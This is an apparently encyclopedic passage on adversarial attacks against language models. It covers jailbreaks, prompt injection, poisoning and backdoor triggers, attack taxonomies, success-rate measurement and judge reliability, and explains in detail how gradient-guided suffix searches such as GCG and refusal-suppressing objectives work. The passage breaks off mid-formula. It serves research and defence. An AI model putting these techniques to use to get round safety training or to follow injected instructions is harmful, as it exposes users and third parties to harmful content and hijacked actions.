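# Adversarial attacks on generative language models and their transfer across tasks

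## How text generators work and how an attack changes their output

An adversarial attack on a generative language model is an attempt to make the model produce output that its developer tried to prevent. The attacker may write an unusual prompt, run a program that searches for a string to add to a prompt, or plant examples in the model's training data. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and developers train most of them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers study how attacks get past that training and whether an attack built for one model or purpose also works on another, both of which depend on what a language model computes.

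### From tokens to whole texts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens (Aboulalaâ, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different replies.

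Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If a model assigns the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the text is their product, 0.18. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count. That is too many to list with their probabilities, but the probability of any one text can be calculated by multiplying just a hundred predicted probabilities.

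Suppose a text consists of a request, x, followed by a reply, y. Each token has a probability given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x) for the request's tokens and p(y | x) for the reply's tokens, so the probability of the whole text is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). A model of whole texts is therefore a model of the joint distribution of requests and replies, from which the probability of a reply given a request can be derived.

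A classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns an input x to one of a fixed set of labels y. Developers usually train it to model only p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the joint probability of input and label with the equation log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x). A joint model also has to learn p(x), which is how likely each input is. A spam filter can sort email very well without learning how likely any particular email is.

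The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that each step of a text generator is itself a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a generator takes its own output as part of its next input, so an early token affects everything after it. For example, a reply that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and refusal

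Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to raise the probability the model assigns to a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Aboulalaâ shows that fitting the joint distribution of that text is the same as fitting all the next-token predictions at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs. Pretraining therefore fits both questions and answers, including harmful ones.

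Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove in *Mission Impossible* that a model that imitates its corpus well will also imitate the harmful part of it, provided harmful prompts are not too rare. They measure a model's error on a prompt as the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of answers. A small average error over all prompts limits the average error on harmful ones. If a fifth of all prompts are harmful and the average error over all prompts is 0.02, the average error on the harmful ones is at most 0.10.

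A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on pairs of prompts and good responses. This stage is called instruction tuning. Developers usually count only the response's tokens in the training objective, which drops log p(x) from the sum above and leaves log p(y | x). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's answer, and that predicting the user's question is wasted effort.

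Response-only training is a convention that some researchers have questioned. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the prompt's tokens in the objective. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different loss weights on prompt and response, using five base models and three datasets. The response-only objective did not give the best average score on five benchmarks in any of the 15 combinations, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. Some of that gain probably comes from picking the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores, and none of the benchmarks measured resistance to attack. The convention matters here because it makes the description of a chat model as a joint distribution less exact. The model still assigns a probability to any request, but after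 pretraining the usual objective does not keep that probability accurate.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a common sequence in its guide to attacks on AI. People write ideal responses for the model to imitate, then others compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from the comparisons to score any response. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then raises the probability of responses that score well. Aboulalaâ gives the distribution that this last step aims at:

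new p(y | x) ∝ old p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the score, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Suppose the model used to comply with some harmful request 80% of the time, and refusing now scores 4.33β more than complying. The odds shift by a factor of e^4.33, or about 76, from 4 to 1 in favour of complying to 19 to 1 against. Compliance falls to 5%, and no finite score would bring it to zero.

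Real training only approximates the ideal that the formula describes, and many products discard the least probable tokens before each draw, which makes some rare replies impossible. Still, there is evidence that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. Su and colleagues assume this in their proofs and cite experiments in which other researchers used plain requests to get varied harmful answers from safety-trained models, changing only the settings of the random draw.

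### Two routes to a harmful reply

A table with invented numbers shows what an attacker can do about that remaining 5%. It divides all request-response pairs into four kinds and gives the joint probability of each.

| | Model complies | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Harmful request | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

If a request is harmful, the model complies with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19), or 5%. If a request is harmless, the model refuses with probability 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin et al., 2025) treats refusal as a detector of harmful requests, so the 0.01 represents the detector's misses and the 0.02 its false alarms. A developer could eliminate the misses by making the model refuse everything, but *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that such a model would be useless.

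The 5% figure is an average, so it could describe quite different behavior. The model might answer each harmful request one time in twenty, in which case anyone who repeats a request twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Or it might always answer 5% of harmful requests and never answer the others, in which case repeating a request doesn't help.

In an attack at the time of use, the attacker leaves the table unchanged and looks for an unusual input in the bottom row. Suppose one odd phrasing of harmful requests accounts for 0.001 of the total probability, and the model complies with 90% of requests in that phrasing. This adds only 0.0009 to the cell of misses, so the average barely changes. But an attacker who uses only that phrasing succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker chooses x, so it does not matter how small p(x) is. An input that makes a safety-trained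 model comply with a request it would normally refuse is called a jailbreak.

*SafeThinker* (2026) defines the attacker's problem as finding the input that maximizes the above product of next-token probabilities for some harmful continuation. Su and colleagues add a restriction that fits much of what attackers do. They split a prompt into a concept, which is the information the attacker wants, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change the query freely but must keep the concept, because an answer about something else would be useless.

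*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, proposes an explanation for why wording can change the probability so much. It treats a safety-trained model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training makes the harmful mode improbable without removing it, and the text in the prompt can make it probable again. Suppose the harmful mode starts at 1%, and the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, each three times as likely under the harmful mode as under the safe one. By Bayes' rule, five such examples raise the probability of the harmful mode to 71%. The two modes are an assumption, and a real network may not contain them, but the calculation shows how a prompt could undo the effect of safety training without changing the model's weights.

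Poisoning, the other route, changes the table itself. The attacker places chosen examples in the training data, and the trained model gives different output probabilities for the same inputs. Crude poisoning might move the bottom row from 0.01 and 0.19 to 0.05 and 0.15, which raises compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 25%, a change that a routine test would detect. A backdoor is harder to detect because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the backdoor trigger. If harmful requests with the trigger make up 0.0001 of all requests, and poisoning raises compliance with them from 5% to 100%, average compliance with harmful requests rises from 5% to about 5.05%.

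### What attackers know and what they want

An attacker's method for either route depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output's probabilities. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. NIST also describes gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Some black-box services also return token probabilities or let the user adjust the random draw, and some let customers train the model further, which lets an attacker change the weights without seeing them.

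NIST lists four aims an attacker may have: to make a system unavailable, to make it perform its task wrongly, to extract private information, and to get around the limits on its use. Jailbreaks serve the last aim. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens, so it may follow text in a web page or an email as if its user had written it. This is called prompt injection, and it can serve all four aims.

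### Three kinds of transfer

Research on adversarial attacks began with classifiers, and NIST traces that work to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image, and that many of these "adversarial examples" also fooled networks with a different design or different training images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this happens because such networks behave largely linearly, so tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large change in the output.

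*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer between classifiers as an example fooling both the source model, on which the attacker developed it, and a target model. Transfer has a broader meaning for text generators, because an attack string is separate from the request it accompanies and the output can be any text.

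An attack transfers between requests when a string or template developed with one harmful request also works on the same model when attached to others. The attacker then does not have to search again for each request. An attack that transfers to many requests is called universal.

In transfer between models, the attacker sends the same text to a different model. This kind of transfer has the clearest practical use, since someone without access to a company's weights can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the company's model. White-box access to the source model can thus make up for having only black-box access to the target. An experiment may change both the model and the request, in which case it is unclear which change caused a failure.

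An attack transfers between tasks when it also works on a different type of task. For example, a string developed to obtain forbidden instructions might also make a model summarise a document wrongly or mislabel a film review. There is less reason to expect this kind of transfer. A string that makes an agreeable opening sentence more likely has no obvious effect on a task whose correct answer is a single word, unless both tasks depend on something inside the model that the string disturbs.

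## How surveys classify attacks and measure success

Researchers can only say that an attack transfers if they agree on what counts as the same attack and as success, but they often agree on neither. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method of searching for adversarial suffixes, under 29 names in 376 papers. Published success rates are also hard to compare, partly because some studies give the attacker one try per request and others give hundreds.

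### Sorting attacks

Most broadly, surveys divide attacks into those on training and those on the finished model. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows this order, from poisoned fine-tuning data to prompts that attack a deployed model. Surveys also record the attacker's access and goal, and the form of the attack, which may be an optimised string, ordinary language, an encoding, a multi-turn conversation or poisoned data. Attacks also differ in who supplies the malicious text, usually the user in a jailbreak and someone else in prompt injection.

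The table gives the usual case for each main family of attacks. The families overlap because an attacker can, for example, hide an optimised string in a web page.

| Family | Stage | Access | Form | Usual goal | Who supplies the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and distracting sentences | Use | White-box or black-box | Small edits or additions | Wrong answer | User or third party |
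| Adversarial suffixes | Use | White-box, at least to a source model | Optimised string | Harmful content | User |
| Role-play and persuasion | Use | Black-box | Ordinary language | Harmful content | User |
| Prompts by an attacking model | Use | Black-box | Ordinary language, often with revisions after each reply | Harmful content | User |
| Ciphers and rare languages | Use | Black-box | Encoding or translation | Harmful content | User |
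| Gradual conversations | Use | Black-box | Several turns | Harmful content | User |
| Best-of-N | Use | Black-box | Many random variants of one request | Harmful content | User |
| Prompt injection | Use | Black-box | Instructions in a document, web page or tool result | Unwanted action or leaked data | Third party |
| Extraction of training data | Use | Black-box, sometimes with token probabilities | Queries | Leaked data | User |
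| Resource exhaustion | Use | Usually black-box | Inputs that prolong the model's work | Refusal of service | User or third party |
| Changes to internal activity | Use | White-box | Direct intervention in the network | Harmful content | Nobody: the attack needs no such text |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Training | Some control of training data | Poisoned data | Harmful content or wrong answer | Contributor of training data |

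### Categories that came from classifiers

Several of these axes are older than chatbots. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) sorted attacks by access, application, target, granularity (whether the attacker changes characters, words or sentences) and the type of network under attack. The target axis separates untargeted attacks from targeted ones. Suppose a classifier f correctly labels an input x as y, and the attacker changes x to x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) is a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

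Both definitions require that the true label stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is harder to ensure for text than for images. For example, deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its meaning, in which case a classifier should change its label.

Access and granularity carried over to research on chatbots almost unchanged, but the definition of success did not. A request has many acceptable replies, so there is no single correct output for the attacker to change. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), say that a jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original harmful request. They withhold the jailbreak prompt from the judge because its wording may hide that intent. The attacker's purpose has replaced the true label as the thing an attack must preserve.

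The 2019 survey already included some attacks on text generators. One of them tried to make translation and summarisation models produce chosen keywords, or an output entirely different from the original. But the survey's categories do not include making a model break its developer's rules. NIST's taxonomy has evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive AI, and adds one category, misuse, for generative AI.

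### Two classifications from 2026

Xu and colleagues sort 34 jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism:

- use of the model's gradients, token probabilities or similar signals
- small edits, such as reordering the text
- prompts by another language model
- strategies designed by people, such as persuasion
- conversations over several turns
- weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages
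- variations on complete templates

Six of the 34 attacks need full white-box access, three need a surrogate model, and the other 25 need only the target's replies. These labels can be uncertain. The survey's overview lists LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with a search over tokens, as black-box with a surrogate, but its discussion of costs describes the same attack as white-box.

Iyer and colleagues, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers. They merged these into 2,521 distinct attacks and built a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contain examples of 401 types, and the researchers added the other 106 from security literature or their own reasoning. They then placed each type in a grid with four targets and six techniques. Each technique is defined by the defence it gets past. For example, persuasion gets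 past safety training and obfuscation gets past input filters.

The two schemes classify GCG differently. Xu and colleagues classify it by how the attacker finds the string, so they group it with other attacks that use the model's internal signals. Iyer and colleagues list search methods separately and place GCG under obfuscation in their grid because it produces a garbled string. Their obfuscation column also includes ciphers, which Xu and colleagues treat as exploiting the flaws of particular models. *SoK* treats conversations over several turns as a separate type, but Iyer and colleagues group them with role-play and other deception.

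Each scheme suits a different purpose. Someone designing a filter would want to know which attacks produce strange-looking text, and someone estimating how hard an attack is to carry out would want to know whether it requires access to the model's weights. Neither scheme groups attacks by what they disturb inside the model, which would be more useful for predicting transfer.

The two schemes also differ in scope. All the attacks in *SoK* seek harmful output, so they would fit in one row of the grid. Neither scheme covers poisoning. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the training data, and Iyer and colleagues set aside 414 types of training attack that they found in the papers they reviewed.

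The positions in the grid are approximate. Human reviewers judged 92% of 200 sampled classifications correct, but a second language model chose the same cell for only 80.5% of those attacks. The selection of papers is also uneven. Iyer and colleagues checked another survey's references and found only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers in their own collection, although other papers in it described the techniques from the missing 18.

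### What benchmarks leave untested

Iyer and colleagues used the grid to audit six public benchmarks. HarmBench tests 18 attack methods for eliciting harmful content, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test prompt injection against agents (models that can use tools). The other three, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover only attack types that HarmBench also covers. The numbers below are attack types in the taxonomy.

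| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked system or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

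The benchmarks cover 6 of the taxonomy's 24 cells. Iyer and colleagues say that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but in their grid, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two. The taxonomy lists no attack types in one of those cells, theft of information through indirect injection, though both benchmarks test it, so an empty cell does not mean that nobody has studied the attack.

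The benchmarks test 25% of the grid's cells, but those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types. Iyer and colleagues reject the 80% figure as a measure of coverage because it rewards benchmarks for covering what researchers already study most. Neither figure measures how often real attackers use each method. None of the benchmarks tests for disrupted service, and that would be true however the grid was divided.

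Some of the attacks that no benchmark covers are severe. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, and another that cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. Benchmarks also omit attacks on model internals. One of these suppresses the tokens a model uses to refuse, and it succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG on the same set. No benchmark tests direct attempts by users to extract private information, or the use of outside documents to elicit harmful text.

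### One try or many

Studies calculate the attack success rate differently. Xu and colleagues define it as successful attempts divided by all attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies instead report the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked, sometimes after many attempts at each.

Suppose a model complies with a request 5% of the time and every try is independent. The probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the attacker has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. For a success probability p and K tries, the chance is

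1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For the same request to the same model, a study that allows one try would therefore report a 5% success rate, and a study that allows 100 tries would report 99.4%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had tested an attack that changes only the settings of the random draw, and reported success rates of 89% for it and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. But their attack drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single response. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a request on each try, it will answer at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

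To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Repetition helps only with requests that the model sometimes answers. More random settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that otherwise had none, so repeated tries could succeed on more of them.

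The researchers also repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat and got a success rate of 83%. They took the requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which had reported 31% for one try at the plain requests and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% comes from a very random sampling setting that may have produced some nonsense that the judge counted as compliance. Even so, repeating the plain request is a strong baseline, and a paper that reports a new jailbreak's success rate over many tries should show that the jailbreak beats it.

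Xu and colleagues suggest also reporting an attack's stability, measured by the standard deviation of its results. A low value is meant to indicate a reliable attack, but an attack that fails every time has a standard deviation of zero, so the measure is only informative alongside the success rate.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts every response without one as a successful attack. It counts nonsense as compliance and misses responses that apologise before complying. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, says almost all papers now use a model as judge, either a classifier built for the task or a general chat model with grading instructions.

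Gao compared classifier and chat-model judges with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three chat models wrongly flagged fewer responses but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. On this dataset, the classifier would give a success rate about 1.17 times the human figure, while the least sensitive chat model would give less than a tenth of it. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful response changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30% on each of two models.

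Human labels are a better standard, but people disagree too. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 76.0% of 288 responses, and each agreed with a model judge slightly more often, about 82% of the time. Agreement seems to be higher when the attacker wants the model to take an action, probably because it is easier to tell whether an agent followed an injected instruction than whether a text is harmful. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, reports a kappa of 0.905 between people and model judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

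Some requests in the test sets are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Answers to those two allowed requests would still be counted as successful attacks.

### How reliable model judges are

Some validation studies have found that automated judges agree closely with human raters. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false successes. Xu and colleagues found that a judge made of several cooperating models came within 0.34 percentage points of the attack success rate measured by human raters, compared with 8.33 points for LlamaGuard. Comparing overall rates can hide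 a judge's errors, because false successes and missed successes cancel out. But the cooperating models also had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.99 on individual responses.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters agreed with a model judge on only 22% of the responses it had marked as harmful. The responses came from five attacks, including plain requests, GCG and Best-of-N, on four models with public weights. The raters scored 6,642 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful even if the information was wrong. Only 1,437 responses met this standard.

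The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to 50%. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Making the judges stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem, and on some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

The title overstates the result somewhat. The researchers discarded everything the first judge had marked as safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. They showed that the four judges were nearly useless for checking another judge's positive verdicts, but the judges could still be highly accurate on a more ordinary sample.

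A judge can be accurate overall and still inflate success rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It classifies about 90% of the responses correctly. But it flags roughly 48 harmful responses and 95 harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

Repeated tries increase the effect of judge errors, because each response is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request. If a judge mistook one refusal in 10,000 for a success, with independent errors, it would record a success for 63% of the requests that the model refused all 10,000 times. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it.

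The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people consider harmful. It removes false successes but does not restore missed ones, so it would make matters worse for judges like Gao's chat models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an equation that includes both kinds of error, for one try per request:

reported rate = c × a + w × (1 − a)

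Here a is the true success rate, c is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and w is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 50% for two models. If c is 76% and w is 16% on the first model's responses, the reported rate is 46%. If c is 90% and w is 30% on the second model's responses, the reported rate is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but the second looks much less safe.

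A gap of that size between two published rates may therefore come entirely from the judge, even if both studies used the same requests and number of tries. A gap between 5% and 95% under the same conditions is much harder to attribute to the judge alone. To interpret the smaller gaps, researchers need the judge's error rates for each model and each attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely report.

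This problem especially affects measurements of transfer because they compare responses from different models. Suppose an attack actually succeeds 10% of the time on both the source model, where it was developed, and the target model, and the judge catches 95% of harmful responses from each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the source's harmless responses and 15% of the target's, the reported success rates are 11% and 23%, and the attack appears to work about twice as well on the target.

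## Gradient-guided attacks on models with open weights

Gradient-guided attacks use a model's weights to decide which tokens of a prompt to change, and they usually produce a string that looks like gibberish. An attacker can often attach the same string to many inputs. Researchers showed this first on models without safety training and later on chat models that refuse harmful requests.

### Universal adversarial triggers

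Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for "universal adversarial triggers", short strings that would cause a chosen error on any input in a dataset. Unlike backdoor triggers, these strings don't require poisoned training data.

The researchers used the same search method on four kinds of model: classifiers of film reviews, classifiers that judge how two sentences are related, a model that answers questions about a paragraph, and GPT-2, OpenAI's early text generator. They changed only the loss, which is the number the search minimizes. For a classifier, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the wrong label that the attacker wants. For GPT-2, it is low when the model gives a high probability to a set of racist sentences.

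The search starts with a placeholder, such as the word "the" repeated three times, in front of every input in a batch. It then has to decide which tokens to put in instead. Testing every token in the vocabulary would take one run of the model per token and input, but the gradient gives a rough estimate for all of them at once. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the loss at e, then

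change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, e is (1, 0) and g is (0.1, −0.3). A replacement at (0, 1) has an estimated effect of −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, so it should lower the loss. A replacement at (2, 0) has an estimated effect of +0.1, so it should raise it. Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over the batch, which favours tokens that help on many inputs. Scoring the whole vocabulary this way costs less than a single run of the model.

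The formula assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. That is reasonable for tiny changes, but replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The search therefore takes the most promising candidates for each position, measures their actual loss on the batch and keeps the best. Measuring more candidates greatly improved the results.

Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Three other words cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers had banned words that express an opinion, because otherwise the search could have added praise or insults. Longer strings worked better. One word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

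The inference classifiers read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on implied sentences from 89.5% to 0.03%. The attack was much less effective on contradictions, where the most effective word lowered accuracy only from 86.3% to 73.3%.

For the question-answering model, the string contained a wrong answer that the researchers chose, surrounded by tokens that the search found. The model gave exactly that answer to 32% of "why" questions and to between 44% and 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. With GPT-2, a six-token string led to explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the string's most suggestive word.

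Wallace and colleagues traced much of this to shortcuts in the training data. The most effective word against the inference classifiers was also the word most strongly associated with the "contradiction" label in the dataset. Choosing words strongly associated with a label, without any search, cut one model's accuracy on implied sentences to below 4%. The question-answering model chose text that looked like the right type of answer. When the researchers reduced each question to its question word, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time.

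They had no similar explanation for GPT-2, whose trigger made no sense to a reader. GPT-2 also had no safety training, so the trigger only had to steer the model towards a kind of text it had already learned, without having to overcome a refusal.

### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the same idea to models that do refuse. Their method, GCG, leaves the harmful request as it is and changes only the suffix. The goal is to make the model open its reply by agreeing and restating the request. If x is the request with its suffix and y* is that opening, the loss is

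L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

Raising the probability of an opening from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers its loss from 6.9 to 0.7. Zou and colleagues expect that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to answer.

A complete harmful answer would be a poor target for the suffix search, because many other answers would serve the attacker as well and each answer fits only one request. The first word of agreement alone would also be a poor target, because the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would still say "Sure".

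With its published settings, GCG runs the model on only a small fraction of the possible single-token swaps at each step. The suffix has 20 tokens, and the two models attacked, Llama 2 and Vicuna, have a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, counting the tokens already in place. GCG computes one gradient, uses it to estimate the effect of every swap, and shortlists the best 256 for each position, or 5,120 in total. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to measure the actual loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next step from the new suffix.

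Each step therefore changes one token and tests 0.08% of the possible swaps. A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 swaps, while trying every swap at every step would require 320 million tests. The gradient only has to get some good swaps onto the shortlist, because GCG chooses the final swap by its measured loss. GCG makes the best of the 512 swaps even if the result is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

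GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method called AutoPrompt, which picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

GCG can search for a single suffix for many requests by summing the gradients and losses from all of them. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all those so far, which gave better results than starting with the full set. The sums can also include several models if they use the same tokenizer. Zou and colleagues used this multi-model version to make suffixes that they also tested on commercial models.

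They tested the method on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote for the purpose. In one test the model had to produce an exact harmful string, and in the others it had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request. The table gives success rates on 2023 models with about seven billion weights (7B).

| Test | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Llama 2 Chat | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 Chat |
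|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Each request with its own suffix | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The change from one position to all positions mattered most on the harder tasks. On Vicuna, which had weak safety training, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at getting harmful requests answered. (The paper's text once gives 55% instead of 57% for exact strings on Llama 2.)

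These figures are best treated as historical results. Two later studies, which used different requests and judges, optimized a separate GCG suffix for each request. They measured success rates of 34% and 36% on Llama 2, but only 2% and 9% on Llama 3, which was released in 2024.

Oddly, the table shows that on Llama 2, a suffix made for a particular request worked 56% of the time, but a single suffix made for 25 requests worked on 84% of requests that the search had not used.

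### Why one suffix can work on many requests

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix optimized on a single request can work on many others, so searching over 25 requests is not necessary to make a suffix general. (This Huang is not the one whose sampling attack Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.) The team ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

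The researchers chose the best suffix with the same 50 requests that they used to measure it, which somewhat inflates its apparent success. But this selection cannot explain why a suffix picked at random did better on average across all the requests than suffixes did on the requests used to find them.

GCG's search must stop well short of the best possible suffix for each request, since otherwise no other suffix could beat the one it finds. Huang and colleagues found that the result depends partly on chance, as ten random seeds gave suffixes of very different strength. It also depends on the request used in the search. Over ten runs, the five best requests produced significantly more universal suffixes than the five worst. Huang and colleagues suspect that the objective is another cause, because a high probability for one particular opening may be a poor guide to whether the model will comply.

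*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes one way GCG's objective can mislead. The loss averages over all the tokens of the opening, but the first token largely decides whether the model refuses. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.95, given those before it. Another suffix gives every token a probability of 0.6. The average loss is about 0.51 for both but slightly lower for the first suffix, so GCG would choose it, even though the reply would start agreeably only 1% of the time, compared with 60% for the second.

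Both groups changed the objective so that the search also works against refusal. Zhou and colleagues make typical refusal phrases less likely. Huang and colleagues use the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had shown that a model tends to refuse when its activity has a large component in this direction. Their objective, called IRIS, is

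L(x) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r · h)²

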